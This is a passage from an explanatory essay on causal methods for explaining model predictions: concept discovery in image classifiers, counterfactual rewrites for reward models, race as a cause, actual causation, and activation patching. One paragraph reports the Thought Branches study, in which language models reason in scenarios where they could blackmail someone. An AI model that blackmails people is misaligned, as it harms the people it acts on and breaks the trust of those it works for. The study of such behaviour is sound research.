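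Sani and colleagues also applied the method to two image classifiers. One sorted 3,538 photographs of birds into nine groups, with 87% accuracy on test images. Across 50 resampled copies of the data, FCI most consistently marked wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes. Methods that highlight important pixels can't separate wing shape from wing pattern, because both occupy the same part of the picture.

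The other classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays and was right on 75% of test images. The most consistent concepts were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) and fluid around the lung. All three make medical sense, but nobody knows the true causes of either classifier's predictions, so these results are only plausible. The dataset also had only 240 images, and the researchers picked the 120 healthy ones because their reports listed no findings, so every finding in the table belongs to a pneumonia patient. Selecting images this way can itself create associations, and the researchers used a type of graph that does not represent selection.

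The method also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Editing an image can, provided the edit changes nothing else that matters to the prediction. Sani and colleagues describe a 2020 incident in which Google's image-labelling service gave the label "gun" to a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. After someone crudely recoloured the skin beige, the label became "monocular". This suggests that skin colour affected the label, but with a single rough edit we can't rule out that some other change in the picture was responsible.

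### Edited pairs of texts

Text is easier to edit than a photograph. An analyst can rewrite a review so that it praises the food instead of criticising it, run the model on both versions, and subtract one prediction from the other. The best-known early benchmark for this, CEBaB (2022), paid people to rewrite short restaurant reviews. Language models now do most of the rewriting, and they tend to change more than instructed.

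Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show how much this can matter for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to guide its training. They took film reviews, added typos to those that began with a vowel, and tried to measure the effect of beginning with a vowel on the score, which should be about zero. One review with added typos scored −7.6. They told GPT-4o to make it begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

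Their solution is to rewrite the text again, back to its original state, and compare the two rewrites. For a text y that has the attribute, with R for the reward and Re(y, 0) for a rewrite that removes the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

The second rewrite of the review again began with a vowel but had no typos. It also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is 0. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

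The method is guaranteed to work if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the score adds to the effect of everything else without interacting with it. Typo correction fits the first assumption, because GPT-4o corrects typos in both directions. But a rewrite that makes an answer more helpful often makes it longer, and the reverse rewrite makes it shorter, so the difference in length remains in the comparison. This is an error unless extra detail is part of what "helpful" means.

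When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than the raw differences between texts with and without these attributes. One of the models was meant to correct an earlier model's preference for long answers, and its estimated improvement was also smaller than the raw differences suggested. The true effects are unknown, so these estimates can't be checked against them, but the raw differences clearly mix the effects of several attributes.

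Another solution is to treat the edit itself as the intervention. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that a prompt such as "make this angrier" may change other aspects of a text, and aims only to estimate the effect of a given rewrite. That effect is well defined, but it is the effect of everything the prompt changes, which may include more than anger.

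Edits can also make an effect look too small. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied the reasoning that language models write before they act, in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. The researchers replaced sentences in this reasoning and looked at what the model wrote next. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no effect on the next stretch of text 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model generated at that point. Handwritten sentences also barely changed how often the model went on to blackmail. This is probably because the model treats a sentence it would not have written as a mistake and corrects it.

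### Texts written from a causal model

All these studies lack a reliable standard for real texts. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) creates one by generating the texts from structural equations. In its data on job applicants, the equations first set concepts such as each person's gender, race, age, education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement that fits these values, following a template and a short description of the writer. To produce the counterfactual text, the researchers change one concept and recalculate those that depend on it, keeping the noise the same. GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the same template and description, with random sampling turned off.

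The result is a total effect, because changing an applicant's gender can also change the education described in the statement. Under Goyal and colleagues' definition, education would have stayed the same.

Toker and colleagues made two more datasets in the same way, one of interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work and one of forum posts about symptoms, for a total of about 3,200 text pairs. They used the datasets to test eight explanation methods on five models. One score measures the error in the estimated effects, where 0 is perfect. Another measures how often a method orders two effects correctly, where guessing would score about 0.5.

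Texts edited by a language model did poorly, with an error of 0.55 and an order score of 0.49. The best method searches existing texts for a similar one with the desired concept value, judging similarity with a network trained on the same prediction task. It had an error of 0.34 and an order score of 0.74. On CEBaB, however, edits by language models had been the best method. Toker and colleagues suggest that this was because CEBaB's standard also consisted of edits, written by people, which language models imitate well.

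Their standard also has a weakness, because changing one value in the instructions can alter GPT-4o's wording throughout the statement, and the "true" effect includes the response of the model being explained to all of those changes. This probably lowers the scores of every method, so it doesn't explain why edits did worse than matching.

The researchers also measured how strongly each model responds to a concept by adding up the absolute changes in its predicted probabilities. The table compares GPT-4o, which had no training on these data, with Qwen-2.5, a small language model the researchers trained on the data.

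| Data | Concept | Effect in the equations | Qwen-2.5 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violence at work | Race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Violence at work | Gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| Violence at work | Age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| Job applicants | Race | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Job applicants | Gender | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Job applicants | Age | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o responds little to demographic concepts, probably because its developers trained it not to. Their results only partly support this. In the nursing data, GPT-4o responded to race more strongly than any of the other four models did. It also responded less than the trained models did to general weakness, a symptom with no demographic meaning. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o was not given the training data, so it could not learn relationships that the researchers had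 invented. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the results may not apply to current models.

In the equations for job applicants, gender affects the quality label only through other attributes such as education and work experience. GPT-4o's response of 0.21 could therefore come entirely from the education and experience in the statement, so we can't tell from it whether the model would treat a man and a woman with the same career differently.

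### Three ways to change race or sex

Toker and colleagues could change an applicant's gender because they had written the equations. For real people, "the effect of race" or "the effect of sex" can refer to at least three different changes:

- **The recorded field.** A clerk changes the entry in a file. The effect on a prediction is an ordinary input effect, and it is zero if the model doesn't receive the field.
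- **What a decision-maker perceives.** An experimenter changes a signal, such as the name on a CV. In a well-known 2004 study, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names.
- **The category itself.** The person would have been of another race or sex, and other things in that person's life would have been different as a result.

In the tutoring example, the effect of group membership on the prediction can be zero, negative or positive, depending on how the effect is defined. Suppose the lottery is unfair and gives students from one group one unit less tutoring than the rest, and that the groups are otherwise alike. The pay predictor, 2S − T, doesn't take group as an input, so editing the group field doesn't change the prediction. Belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers both tutoring and the test score by 1, which lowers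 the prediction by 1. An analyst might hold the test score fixed to compare equally qualified students. Then only tutoring falls, and the prediction rises by 1.

So the same predictor can look neutral, biased against the group or biased in its favour. The school can calculate all three numbers from the equations, but the equations don't determine which one measures discrimination.

### The objection to changing the category

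Some statisticians hold that race cannot be a cause because nobody can assign it. It is fixed at birth, and nearly everything else about a person comes later. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) thinks this misses the main problem, since a cause can be well defined even if nobody can manipulate it. She objects instead that race is not a separate trait that could differ while the rest of the person stays the same.

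She defends the view that racial categories come from a history of slavery, segregation and unequal opportunity, and that a person's position in that history is part of what race is. On this view, asking how a Black man would fare if he were white but otherwise identical is like asking how many people would have ridden the Washington metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in January 2017. Too many earlier events would also have to change, and the question doesn't specify them.

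The usual way around this is a 2011 proposal by James Greiner and Donald Rubin to study perceived race. The decision-maker is then the subject of the experiment, and the treatment occurs when that person learns or guesses the applicant's race. Whatever happened earlier in the applicant's life counts as background that the analyst can hold fixed. The proposal assumes that all decision-makers have the same idea of each race, and that it doesn't matter how they come to perceive it.

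Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceived race isn't separable either. They take the example of a prosecutor who decides whether to bring charges. Researchers define the effect of perceived race as

E[Y(black, x) − Y(white, x)],

where Y is 1 if the prosecutor brings charges and x stands for all the "non-race" features of the case. But perceiving someone as Black may already involve beliefs about that person's income or criminal record. If so, holding these beliefs fixed removes part of the treatment. A researcher might still want to do that, on the grounds that only the rest of the effect is unfair, but this is a moral judgement and not a statistical correction.

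Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers who test for discrimination to state what they take race to be and what they consider fair treatment, but don't claim that such tests are impossible.

When a language model makes a prediction from a CV, an auditor can swap the name and get the exact effect on the prediction. But the name may also change how the model interprets other lines of the CV, and it may suggest social class or age as well as race, so the share of the effect that is due to race is not well defined.

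### Replies

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 to narrow the question by treating race as a "bundle of sticks" and studying one component at a time, such as a name, a skin tone or a neighbourhood. Audits that vary a single signal fit this approach, but Kohler-Hausmann worries that changing one component can alter what the others mean. For example, a Black-sounding name may change how an employer interprets the applicant's university or home town.

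Naftali Weinberger suggested in 2022 that names are only signals of race, so an experimenter can change the name without changing race. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, reply that universities, incomes and social standing would then have to be signals too. That would leave race as little more than appearance and ancestry, the view Kohler-Hausmann rejects.

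Some fairness methods divide the effect of race by causal path and count only the paths the analyst considers unfair. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) objects that these methods still treat race as a variable that can be changed at the top of a causal diagram, as if it were separate from the variables below it.

Mossé and colleagues offer a different solution, using two causal models at different levels of detail. In their example, a bird pecks at anything red. The detailed model contains shades such as crimson and cyan, and the simpler one contains only red and blue. Changing red to blue always changes the shade too, but this is not a problem because the two variables are never in the same model. The simpler model is valid if every change of shade that counts as a change from red to blue has the same effect on pecking.

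Race can be a summary of more detailed attributes, so that changing race means changing some of them. Whether race works as a single cause is then partly an empirical question. On a CV, changing "Greg" to "Jamal" or "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, would probably change the race a reader infers. If the two changes have very different effects on callbacks, there is no single effect of race, and the researcher has to decide how to combine the two effects.

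This answers the objection that a causal model of race must be incoherent, but it leaves open which attributes should change. Mossé and colleagues agree that this is partly a moral question. The US Supreme Court heard a case in which an employer had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and concluded that he was fired because of his sex. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have been fired. Similarly, the effect for the pay predictor is −1 or +1 depending on whether the test score may change along with the group.

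## Effects in a single case

The Supreme Court had to decide why one man lost his job, and an average over employees could not answer that question. People ask similar questions about predictions. The pay predictor, 2S − T, returns 3 for the student with one unit of tutoring and a test score of 2. The student might ask whether the tutoring caused that prediction.

### Recovering the noise and running the equations again

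Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps:

1. Recover the noise. Since S = T + A, this student's ability is 2 − 1 = 1.
2. Intervene. Replace the equation for tutoring with a constant, here T := 0, which means average tutoring.
3. Recompute, with the same noise. The score becomes 0 + 1 = 1, and the prediction becomes 2 · 1 − 0 = 2.

The extra unit of tutoring therefore raised this student's prediction from 2 to 3. But if a clerk changes only the recorded hours to 0, the model still receives a score of 2 and returns 2 · 2 − 0 = 4.

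The first step makes the answer specific to this student. If everyone's tutoring is set to 0, the average prediction is 0 because average ability is 0, but this student's ability is 1. Loftus and colleagues use the same three steps to draw the individual curves in their plots. When the data don't determine a case's noise exactly, the first step gives a probability distribution over the noise's possible values, so the answer is also a distribution.

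### When either cause would have been enough

The "but-for" test that courts use compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. It fails when causes are redundant. Suppose a bank's program flags a payment if it is unusually large (x₁ = 1) or comes from abroad (x₂ = 1), so f = x₁ OR x₂. If a large payment comes from abroad, the program would still flag it after a change to either input alone. By the but-for test, neither input caused the flag, although the program would not have flagged a small domestic payment.

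Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" in 2001 to handle such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In this version, a group of variables X with values x is an actual cause of a result if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** X = x and the result both actually happened.
- **AC2:** There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that the result would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values.
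- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. For the flagged payment, x₁ = 1 meets AC1 but not AC2, because setting x₁ to 0 leaves the flag in place whether or not the analyst holds x₂ at its actual value of 1. The same is true of x₂ = 1. The two together meet AC2, since setting both to 0 removes the flag, and they meet AC3 because neither meets AC2 alone. So the pair is the actual cause, and each input is part of it. If the program required both conditions (x₁ AND x₂), each input would be a cause by itself.

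Holding variables fixed matters when effects cancel, as they do if tutoring raises the score by only half a unit (S := 0.5T + A). A student with T = 1 and A = 1 then scores 1.5 and gets a prediction of 2. The prediction would also be 2 with T = 0, so tutoring fails the but-for test. But with the score held at its actual value of 1.5, setting T to 0 changes the prediction to 3, so tutoring is an actual cause of the prediction.

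Whether an input counts as a cause can also depend on how the program reaches its answer. In an example Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's would have broken the bottle otherwise, but most people would call only Suzy's throw the cause. Similarly, a program can check the size of a payment first and look at the country only if the size is normal. Its output is still x₁ OR x₂. For the large foreign payment, the country check never raised a flag, so an analyst who adds that check to the causal model as a variable can hold it at "no flag". Changing the size then removes the flag, so the size alone is the cause.

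### Which contingencies to allow

The main objection to this approach is that the verdict depends on which hypothetical situations, or contingencies, the analyst may consider. The 2001 definition let the analyst set the other variables to values they never had, subject to a further condition. Some strange things therefore counted as causes. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots a gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C hadn't.

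The 2005 revision fixed this example, but other counterexamples followed. In an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the two voters on the losing side are not causes of the victory. If there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, the 2005 definition counts those two voters as causes. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that structural equations are not enough and added information about what is normal.

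The 2015 version avoids both problems because it lets the analyst hold other variables only at their actual values. This restriction also makes causes easier to check, but deciding whether a single value is a cause is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large model.

Some cases still require a judgement about what is normal. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. Under all three versions, the antidote is a cause of survival, because the same poison would have killed the victim without it. Most people disagree, because the assassin would not have added poison without the antidote. An extended definition excludes contingencies that are less normal than what happened, and poison without the antidote is arguably one of them.

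The tutoring example with cancelling effects has the same structure. A student who scores 1.5 without the extra tutoring may be an abnormal contingency for the school, but a clerk can easily enter that combination in a file. Halpern doesn't claim to have found the right definition and says there is no convincing way to argue that any definition is right. I think it is more useful to report which changes alter a prediction than to argue about which of them to call causes.

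### The pixels that are enough for a label

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) defines explanation in terms of actual causes. An explanation is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the result in every situation under consideration, and at least one of the values must be part of an actual cause. By this definition, the flagged payment has two explanations, its size and its origin, because either one guarantees the flag.

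Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, turned the idea into a program called ReX. It treats each pixel as a switch that is either on (the original value) or masked, and looks for a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when the program masks everything else. Finding an exact answer is intractable, so ReX approximates it:

1. Cut the image into four random rectangles and run the classifier on every combination of them.
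2. Give each rectangle a responsibility score, which is higher if it needs fewer other rectangles to keep the label.
3. Cut the most responsible rectangles into four and repeat until the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels.
4. Do all this from 20 random starting cuts and average the scores.
5. Starting from a fully masked image, add pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

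The number of times ReX runs the classifier grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels. It took about 6 seconds per image, compared with about 4 seconds for Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's inner layers. The table shows the average share of an ImageNet photograph that each tool needed to keep the label, for three classifiers:

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
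| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

This comparison favours ReX, because the other tools only rank pixels and aren't designed to find small sufficient sets. A fairer test used photographs with black patches that didn't change the label. With ResNet50, 97% of the pixels that ReX chose were outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools. But on a set of complex photographs, 62% of ReX's pixels were on the main object, compared with 67% for Grad-CAM.

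Chockler and colleagues found that redundancy was common. They extracted several separate explanations from most images, including four from one photograph of a starfish. A tool that returns only one set of pixels does not show this redundancy.

ReX guarantees that a set of pixels is enough for a label only when everything else is masked. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a small set of pixels that was enough for the label "ladybug" against a black background, but restoring a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The full photograph was again labeled "ladybug".

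They therefore also looked for complete sets of pixels, which keep the label when shown alone and change it when masked. For a photograph of a colobus monkey, masking the complete set changed the label to "guenon", another monkey. This suggests that the classifier uses those pixels to distinguish the two.

A classifier can also keep its original label with very little confidence. For one sufficient set for "washbasin", the confidence was 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole photograph. On average, about 4% of an image was enough to produce the label, but it took about 53% to meet the conditions for a complete set and match the original confidence. Computing all the sets took about 6 seconds per image for two of the classifiers and 16 for the third.

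### Scores for sets of inputs

ReX asks only whether a set of pixels keeps the label. Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, score how close any set of inputs comes to guaranteeing a result. For a set G and an observed result y, their score is

score(G) = 1 − log P(Y = y | do(X_G = x_G)) / log P(Y = y).

The score is 1 if setting the inputs in G to their observed values guarantees the result, 0 if it leaves the result's probability unchanged, and negative if it makes the result less likely. Y can be a prediction or a real outcome.

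In their main example, a system fails only if two components both fail. The components fail independently with probabilities 0.1 and 0.8, so the probability of a system failure is 0.08. Setting the first component to "failed" raises this probability to 0.8, for a score of 1 − log 0.8 / log 0.08 ≈ 0.9. Setting the second to "failed" raises it only to 0.1, for a score of about 0.1. Although both component failures are but-for causes of the system failure, the rarer one gets the higher score.

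For the flagged payment, size and origin each score 1, and so does the pair. Shapley shares can't represent this, because they must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. Removing the flag requires changing at least one input in every set that scores 1, which here means changing both the size and the origin.

ICECREAM tries the smallest sets of inputs first and returns all sets of the smallest size that reach a chosen threshold. Oesterle and colleagues applied it to a random forest trained on 1,000 German loan applications. For one applicant whom the model rated high-risk, age group, housing and job status together were enough to reach the threshold. The rating stayed extremely stable when the researchers randomised the other 18 inputs. The top three inputs by SHAP score were the loan's purpose, housing and personal status. When the researchers used the SHAP order to choose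 which inputs to randomise, the rating stayed stable with 16 randomised. Averaged over applicants, the two methods kept predictions about equally stable, but ICECREAM also shows how many inputs are needed.

ICECREAM did much better at finding the source of errors in a simulated cloud service with ten components. When a failure required more than two errors, it identified them with close to 100% accuracy, while the accuracy of the other methods fell sharply. But the researchers gave it the structure of the system, which engineers may not know completely. Its score also doesn't work for continuous results such as predicted pay, and the number of sets grows so fast that the loan experiment stopped at four inputs.

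### What an experiment leaves open

Running the program twice is enough to find a recorded input's effect on one prediction, but a real attribute's effect also depends on what the person's other attributes would have been if that attribute had been different. The three steps gave a single answer for the student only because we knew the equation S := T + A.

Even a perfect experiment may not supply such an equation. Gao and Zhao give an example that works equally well for tutoring. A coin decides which students get a tutor. Half of those without a tutor score −2 and half score 0, while half of those with a tutor score 0 and half score 2. A model returns the score as its prediction. Two different stories fit these results:

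- A tutor adds 2 to every student's score.
- A tutor adds 4 to the scores of half the students and nothing to the rest.

A student who had a tutor and scored 0 would have scored −2 without the tutor in the first story and 0 in the second. The tutor therefore either raised the prediction by 2 or made no difference. We couldn't find out which by running a bigger experiment, since nobody can observe the same student both with and without a tutor.

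The experiment does bound the effect on a single student. Every student would score either −2 or 0 without a tutor, so the effect on the student who scored 0 is between 0 and 2, and the effect on a student who had a tutor and scored 2 is between 2 and 4. The tutor certainly helped the second student, but may not have helped the first.

For yes-or-no predictions, the bounds are on the share of people for whom the cause mattered. Suppose a lottery assigns some loan applicants to a budgeting course, and a model approves 70% of those assigned to it and 40% of the others. If the course never hurts anyone's chances, 30% of applicants would get approval only with the course. That share could be as high as 60% with the same average effect of 30 percentage points, but then another 30% would get approval only without the course.

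### Redrawing one variable's noise

Gao and Zhao use individual counterfactuals to define counterfactual explainability, a measure for a whole population. The idea comes from twin studies. If each person had a twin with the same environment but a fresh draw of genes, larger differences in height between twins would mean that genes explain more of the variation in height.

In a causal model, the analyst redraws the noise of one variable, or of a group G, keeps all the other noise and runs the equations again. If f gives the result as a function of all the noise terms E, and E′ is a fresh draw, the explainability of G is

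Var( f(E) − f(E′_G, E_rest) ) / ( 2 · Var(f(E)) ).

Redrawing all the noise gives two unrelated results, whose difference has twice the variance of one result. Dividing by 2 therefore keeps the measure between 0 and 1.

The pay predictor's output is T + 2A, where T is tutoring's own noise and A is the score's own noise. The output's variance is 1 + 4 = 5. Redrawing both T and A changes the output by an amount with variance 10. Redrawing only T gives a change with variance 2, so tutoring explains 2/10, or 20%, of the variation in predicted pay. Redrawing only A gives a change with variance 8, so the score explains 80%.

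This definition gives Gao and Zhao the answer they want for the copied video. The copy has no noise of its own, so redrawing its noise changes nothing and the copy explains 0%. Redrawing the original also changes the copy, so the original explains 100%, even if the model reads only the copy.

How much of the variation in a prediction an input explains depends on the causal graph. Suppose a model multiplies two random signs, X₁ and X₂. If they are causally unconnected, X₁ explains 100% of the variation, because redrawing it flips the prediction half the time. But if X₂ is X₁ times another random sign, as in Zhao's example, the prediction always equals that other sign, so X₁ explains none of the variation, even though the data look the same in both cases.

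Even with a known graph, the answer depends on which tutoring story is true. Having a tutor explains 50% of the variation if it adds 2 to every score, and 100% if it adds either 4 or nothing. To get a unique answer, Gao and Zhao assume comonotonicity, which means that an intervention never reverses the order of two cases, so the students who would score highest with a tutor would also score highest without one. Only the first story satisfies this assumption, because in the second the students who score 2 with a tutor would score −2 without one.

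Comonotonicity holds whenever the noise is added, as in S := T + A. But the tutor experiment can't test it, because both stories would produce the same data, and Gao and Zhao acknowledge that it may fail in practice. Even without this assumption, the data show that having a tutor explains at least 50%.

They applied the measure to real incomes in the United States in 1994 and 2018. In their graph, sex and race affect education, and all three affect income. They analysed the logarithm of income separately for eight age groups of US-born adults aged 25 and over. In most groups, the three factors together explained 10% to 15% of the variation. Education explained 5.4% to 15.7%, sex 1.3% to 9.3%, and race almost nothing. Sex explained less in 2018 than in 1994, and less among people under 30 than in older groups. About a third to a half of the share explained by sex came from its interaction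 with education, which suggests that the financial return to education differs between men and women.

These figures depend heavily on how the equations are estimated. Two other methods gave considerably different results. The graph also leaves out family background, which probably affects both education and income.

Racial gaps in income can be large despite the low figure for race. A gap of d between a group that makes up a share p of the population and everyone else adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. Suppose that belonging to a group that makes up 10% of the population lowers each member's income by about 18%. The gap in log income is then 0.2, which adds 0.0036 to the variance, less than 1% of a total variance of 0.5.

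## Tracing an input's effect through the inside of a network

A program can compute the pay prediction 2S − T by doubling the score and subtracting the tutoring, or by first computing the student's ability, S − T, and then adding the score. Both methods return the same prediction for every file, so no experiment on the inputs can show which one a program uses. Someone has to examine the steps in between.

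In a neural network, those steps take place in neurons, each of which holds a number called its activation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wrote every neuron as a structural equation, but then eliminated the hidden layers by substitution. If the hidden layers stay in the model, a researcher can set any neuron's activation, let the rest of the network run as usual and see how the prediction changes. As with an input effect, nothing outside the program can confound the result. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies what trained networks compute internally, relies heavily on such experiments.

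### Swapping activations between two inputs

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats neurons as mediators between a text and a language model's prediction. Researchers can then apply Pearl's definitions of direct and indirect effects by copying activations from one run of the network into another.

Suppose a small network scores restaurant reviews. Let x be 1 if the review calls the food delicious and 0 if it calls the food awful. The network has two neurons, h and k:

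h := 4x

k := 3

Ŷ := h + k + 2x

The term 2x is a route from the text to the score that bypasses both neurons. Four runs are enough to separate the effects:

| Run | h | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Awful" review | 0 | 3 |
| "Delicious" review | 4 | 9 |
| "Awful" review, with h from the "delicious" run | 4 | 7 |
| "Delicious" review, with h from the "awful" run | 0 | 5 |

The total effect of changing the review from awful to delicious is 9 − 3 = 6. The indirect effect through h is 7 − 3 = 4, because the third run changes only h. The direct effect is 5 − 3 = 2, because the fourth run changes the text but keeps h at its old value. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because this network is linear.

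Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. As Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the copying can go in either direction. Copying an activation into a run that lacks some behaviour tests whether the activation is enough to restore it. Copying an activation from that run into one that shows the behaviour tests whether the behaviour depends on the original activation.

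Vig and colleagues applied the method to gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. After "The nurse said that", one version gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13. In another test, using sentences with ambiguous pronouns, they swapped the activity of attention heads, the components that move information between words. Swapping 10 of the small model's 144 heads had as large an effect as swapping all of them.

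### When zeroing and swapping disagree

Researchers often set a neuron to zero instead of swapping its value between inputs, and the two methods can give different results. In the review network, setting k to zero lowers every score by 3, so the score depends on k. But swapping k between reviews changes nothing, because k is always 3 and therefore carries no information about the review.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The 27% drop therefore doesn't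 show that these neurons store the capitals.

A second experiment used questions that take two steps. One was a Lion King riddle whose answer is Scar, but to solve it the model must first work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz copied 12 activations from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the run on the riddle. Across three models, such swaps made the model prefer the intermediate answer (here, Simba) in 28 of 32 cases, while swapping random neurons never did.

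These neurons carry information about the question, but copying in their activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer. Part of the effect is therefore disruption that any foreign activation would cause.

### Concepts that are readable but unused

An easier method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Suppose the review network had a third neuron, r := x, with no connection to the score. A probe could predict the sentiment perfectly from r, but changing r wouldn't change the score.

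The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two further problems with probes. A probe for parts of speech may instead detect how common a word is, since the two are correlated, and a flexible enough probe can succeed by fitting noise.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in image networks that count objects, how much activations affected the prediction didn't match how well probes could read the count from them. In the middle layers, swapping the activations at the objects' positions changed the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at those positions, but swapping them no longer affected the prediction.

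A probe's weights are also a poor guide to which features affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into smaller features and removed some of them from the language model. Removing features chosen by both their activity and the probe's weights changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as removing features chosen by weights alone.

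### What a group of neurons stands for

Researchers can see what happens when they set a group of neurons by running the network. The further claim that the group represents sentiment, or ability, means that the neurons respond to interventions as that variable would in a simpler causal model, much as Mossé and colleagues' model with "red" and "blue" summarises one with many shades. Researchers test this claim by making many swaps and checking whether the simpler model predicts the results.

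The pay predictor shows that two different claims can pass this test. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, d := 2S and t := T, and returns d − t. The obvious description is that it doubles the score and subtracts the tutoring. But a researcher can also define two combinations of the neurons,

s = d/2 and a = d/2 − t.

The output is then s + a, and a equals the student's ability. The student with one unit of tutoring and a score of 2 has an ability of 1. To replace this with the ability of a student at 0 while keeping s at 2, the researcher sets t to 2. The network returns 4 − 2 = 2, as "score plus ability" predicts. Every such swap works, so the network counts as an implementation of both algorithms. A researcher who treats only single neurons as variables would accept the first description and reject the second.

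The test means less when researchers have more freedom in defining variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the definitions can be arbitrarily complicated. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear combinations, such as s and a. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that this rule may be too strict, since some small networks store information in a nonlinear form. At the time, nobody had found a causal variable stored that way in a large pretrained language model.

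### A recipe for stating the claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend that researchers specify three things before making a claim about a network's internals. For neuron h in the review network, they could be:

1. **The quantity.** The average change in the score of an "awful" review when h takes its value from a "delicious" one. "The role of h" would be too vague.
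2. **The class of interventions.** Swaps of h between reviews, with everything downstream running as usual. Zeroing h would be a different intervention.
3. **The explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.** If every positive review in the test contains the word "delicious", h could stand for sentiment or merely for that word. To separate the two, the researcher needs reviews such as "not delicious at all".

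Joshi and colleagues compare the third step to examining two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. Typically, researchers say a swap experiment found "the" circuit for a task, when it found one set of components that can change the output. The count is rough because it depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes".

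They add that a swap cannot show that a component was necessary for a particular output, because necessity is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. This seems too cautious for a single text, since researchers can run the network on that text both with and without the change. The difficulty is choosing the replacement value, which could be zero, an average or a value from another text. Yavuz's capital questions show that this choice can determine the result.

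### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

A very large number of explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 only when its two inputs differ. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The network was small enough that the researchers could search exhaustively for explanations, which they did in two ways.

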